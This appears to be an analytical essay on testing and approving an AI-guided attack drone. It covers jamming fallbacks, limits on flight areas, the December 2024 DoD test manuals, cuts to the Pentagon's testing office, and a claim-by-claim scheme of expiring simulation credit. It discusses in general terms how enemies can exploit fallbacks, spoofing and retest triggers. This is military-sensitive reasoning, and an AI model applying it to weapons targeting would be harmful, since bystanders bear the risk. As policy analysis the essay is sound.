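The guidebook's list of drawbacks doesn't include an enemy who triggers the fallback on purpose, which may be the largest drawback in war. The soldiers near Kyiv who used an intermittent jammer to keep drones circling were exploiting a safe response to a lost signal. If the drone flies home whenever it has had no satellite position for 30 seconds, a modest jammer near each launcher protects the crews well enough that they don't need the cloth.

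Every fallback has some such drawback. A drone that flies home may lead the enemy to the crew that launched it. One that lands gives the enemy a working copy to study. One that circles falls wherever it is when the battery runs out. Blowing the drone up in the air is acceptable over a field but not over a street. Continuing on its motion sensors makes jamming less useful to the enemy, but the drone becomes less accurate the further it flies.

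Even a simple safety rule can create a weakness, as the drone's rule for rejecting spoofed positions did. Testers should therefore treat the fallback as part of the weapon and reward a trained opponent for triggering it. They can also measure how well the drone does if the enemy triggers the fallback on every flight. If the drone continues on motion sensors and still hits 40 percent of launchers, the army can count on about 40 percent against this tactic without predicting how often the enemy will use it. If it returns home and hits none, any jammer can stop its attack, though the army may still prefer that to a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle.

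### Limits on where the drone may fly

An army can also limit the damage from an unknown threat by restricting the mission. It might allow the drone to search only a stretch of open country 12 kilometres long and 8 wide, in daylight, for no more than 15 minutes. If the recognition software fails in a way nobody foresaw, few people will be nearby.

How well a limit works depends on what enforces it. If the drone checks its position only by satellite, a spoofer can lead it out of the area. A physical limit is harder to defeat. A drone whose battery lasts 25 kilometres can't reach a town 40 kilometres away without a very strong tailwind. The army's information about the area can also go out of date, for example if families fleeing the fighting move into farm buildings there.

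If the drone may attack only within a permitted area and a third of the launchers are outside it, the drone loses a third of its targets on the first day, and probably more once the crews work out where the boundary is. The crews may also move closer to a village, which protects the launchers but endangers the villagers. If the army responds by enlarging the area, it gives up the protection it had planned against unknown failures.

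### What the December 2024 manuals require

The Pentagon's operational test office issued two manuals in December 2024 that contain parts of this approach. One of them, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102, Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), covers simulations whose results replace live data. Under the manual, accreditation covers only a stated use, so testers who want to reuse an older simulation must review whether it suits the new purpose. They also may not validate a model with the data used to build it. This rule would expose some radar models that rest on a single set of intercepted signals.

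If testers have no live data for some conditions, they must present the simulated results there as limited. The lack of data "may prevent the accreditation" altogether, so the agency that accredits the simulation has considerable discretion. In place of live data, the manual lets testers use expert judgement, comparison with more detailed models or known physical laws, but physical laws can't predict the enemy's tactics.

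The manual also comes close to describing the limit of simulation. It distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which more samples can reduce, from systematic uncertainty, which is independent of the number of samples. However, it attributes the systematic kind to unknown but constant errors. That definition covers a model that overstates the wing's lift by 3 percent, but not the change when an enemy starts using cloth in the third week of a war. Testers who follow it could therefore estimate both kinds properly and still leave out enemy adaptation.

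Accreditation under the manual has no expiry date. Testers are supposed to keep improving the simulation by predicting results, running live trials and correcting the model, and they may use data from combat. For weapons on the operational test office's oversight list, they must submit the final validation plan at least 30 days before the test or accreditation. If each new countermeasure needed a new plan, this lead time alone would take up half of a 60-day interval. The office can approve exceptions, and would presumably have to do so in a war.

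The second manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101, Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A weapon's test strategy must name the performance measures that testers will re-evaluate during service as the system and the "rapidly changing threat environment" evolve. It must also include a plan to monitor changes that could require more testing. The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Test organisations must support safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode.

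The manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. This set must grow over time and include examples unlike the training data. For the drone, testers would add pictures of launchers with cloth and withhold some so that developers couldn't tune the software to them. The manual's survivability and lethality tests must also include attempts to deceive the AI, corrupt its training data or extract information from it.

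These requirements are sensible, but they don't cover response time, so an army could follow all of them and still take 45 days to deal with the cloth. The person who decides what triggers a retest also runs the programme that the retest would delay.

A larger gap is that the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI" until testing procedures for them mature. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which software such as the drone's camera software learns from labelled examples. If developers used reinforcement learning to teach the drone to evade air defences, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would still apply, but the manual's detailed procedures would not cover that part of the software. Such a drone might adapt better to the enemy than one with fixed tactics, but its testers would have less official guidance.

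The 2025 guidebook goes further than either manual, although it is only advisory. It recommends continued monitoring and red-team attacks after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible. It also describes task-based certification, in which an autonomous system earns approval for one task at a time, much as a trainee does. Testers withhold certification for any task on which the system hasn't proved trustworthy. This is the nearest official equivalent to crediting simulation separately for each claim. However, the Department of Defense assumes in the guidebook that a certified system will improve and take on more tasks, although an adaptive enemy may also make it necessary to withdraw certification for some.

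NATO has adopted some of the same principles in far less detail. Under its 2021 AI strategy, members are to test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The published summary leaves certification to NATO and national procedures and sets no rules for simulated evidence. Two member countries could therefore give a drone's simulated results very different weight and both find that it meets these principles.

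### Staff cuts and a policy rewrite

In the United States, the operational test office does much of the work of checking whether a new threat has made old test results obsolete. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memo, Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

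The Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows that the Pentagon's operational test office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but that still left almost four programmes per civilian position, up from three, and some of those positions are administrative. In a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress cite the audit for a larger drop, from 126 positions to 30.

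The cuts could shorten or lengthen the response time. Fewer reviews may mean faster approvals, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But staff also told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. When a support contract stopped, staff lost ready access to test data for about two months. The office may therefore approve a software change quickly but still be slow to understand why the drone began to miss.

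New drones may also bypass the office entirely through the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the oversight list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements.

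Outsiders can also now see less of the results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website. These had recorded problems such as the F-35 simulator's deficiencies. There is a good argument for keeping some test results secret, since a published threat list would show the enemy which countermeasures testers had missed. But the annual reports were unclassified, and without them the public can't tell whether testers have fixed a known gap.

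In its March 2026 report, DOT&E said that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. It wants to draw on data from a weapon's whole life, including contractors' tests and early use by troops, and to build diagnostics into software so that problems show up sooner. Better diagnostics would make it easier to notice a new countermeasure, which is the step that simulation can't shorten. Relying more on contractors' data is risky because contractors want their weapons to pass.

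GAO's earlier audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), recommended faster, more iterative testing with digital twins and regular feedback from users. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its main test policies by the end of the year, and the Army and Navy were aiming for the end of 2027. According to the August letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon and the services had not yet addressed any of the audit's 13 recommendations.

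Testers probably still follow the December 2024 manuals. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the instruction that the manuals implement and, up to early April 2026, no replacement. The Pentagon has issued new rules piecemeal, including *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), published under its new name, the Department of War. The planned overhaul would be a good time to add expiry dates and response times, but the changes that DOT&E announced include neither.

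### A limited approval for the drone

Evidence that an army plans to collect after approval can be slow to arrive, as it was for the F-15's jamming. If simulation credit expires by default on a fixed date, the people who want to keep using a weapon have to produce new evidence, instead of doubters having to prove that it no longer works.

Suppose the army approves the drone on 1 March. The approval covers one version of the software and refers to a threat list dated 15 February. Some claims about the drone depend much more than others on what the enemy does, so each claim has its own simulation credit.

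| Claim | Simulation credit | Live evidence | When the credit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airframe survives the dive | High | Load tests on real wings | When developers change the airframe |
| The drone reaches the right district without a satellite signal | High | Flights with the receiver switched off | After 180 days, or if a drone drifts more than 500 metres |
| It reaches the right district despite spoofing | Moderate | Flights against several spoofers | After 60 days, or when analysts discover a new method of spoofing |
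| It hits launchers | Low | Trials in which a separate team invents disguises | After 30 days, or after four misses in ten flights |
| It doesn't attack other vehicles | None | Trials with lorries, buses and improvised decoys | No credit to end, but one unexplained attack suspends the approval |

The approval also states its assumptions: the enemy has no working copy of the software, its jammers are no stronger than a truck can power, and no civilians live in the permitted area. If troops lose an intact drone behind enemy lines, the first assumption may be false. The credit for navigation and for hitting launchers is then suspended until testers have trained new opponents with full access to the software.

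The 30-day limit is fairly lenient. If effective countermeasures arrive at random, 60 days apart on average, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will arrive within 30 days. A shorter limit would catch more of them but would keep the testers permanently busy. The army therefore relies mainly on events to end the credit, with the date as a backstop for countermeasures that nobody notices. Before testing for renewal, testers must update the threat list with whatever intelligence analysts and front-line crews have learned since February, because rerunning the old tests is not enough.

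Four or more misses in ten flights is a workable trigger. If the drone still hits 90 percent of launchers, only about 1 in 80 batches of ten flights will set off the trigger by chance. If the hit rate has fallen to 50 percent, each batch has an 83 percent chance of setting it off.

On 20 March the drones miss four launchers out of ten. The credit for hitting launchers ends that day, but the credit for the airframe and for navigation doesn't, because nothing has cast doubt on either. Units may keep flying the drone as long as an operator confirms each target, which requires a radio link that the enemy can jam. Analysts find the cloth in the video, and developers retrain the camera software. Testers check the new version in simulation and fly it on a range against real launchers with cloth. On 9 April, 20 days after the trigger, the army issues a new approval with a longer threat list. It doesn't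 repeat the wing tests, and it reruns the navigation tests only in simulation, to confirm that the update hasn't affected navigation.

The enemy can exploit these rules as well as the drone itself. An enemy who knew about the trigger could disguise a few launchers elaborately, in a way too expensive to use on the rest, just to make the army restrict the drone. Keeping the trigger secret helps, and the army could also let a senior commander restore the credit for hitting launchers for a week at a time, with written reasons, when troops have no other weapon that can reach them. But a commander shouldn't be able to lift a suspension that follows an attack on another vehicle, since the people at risk would be bystanders.
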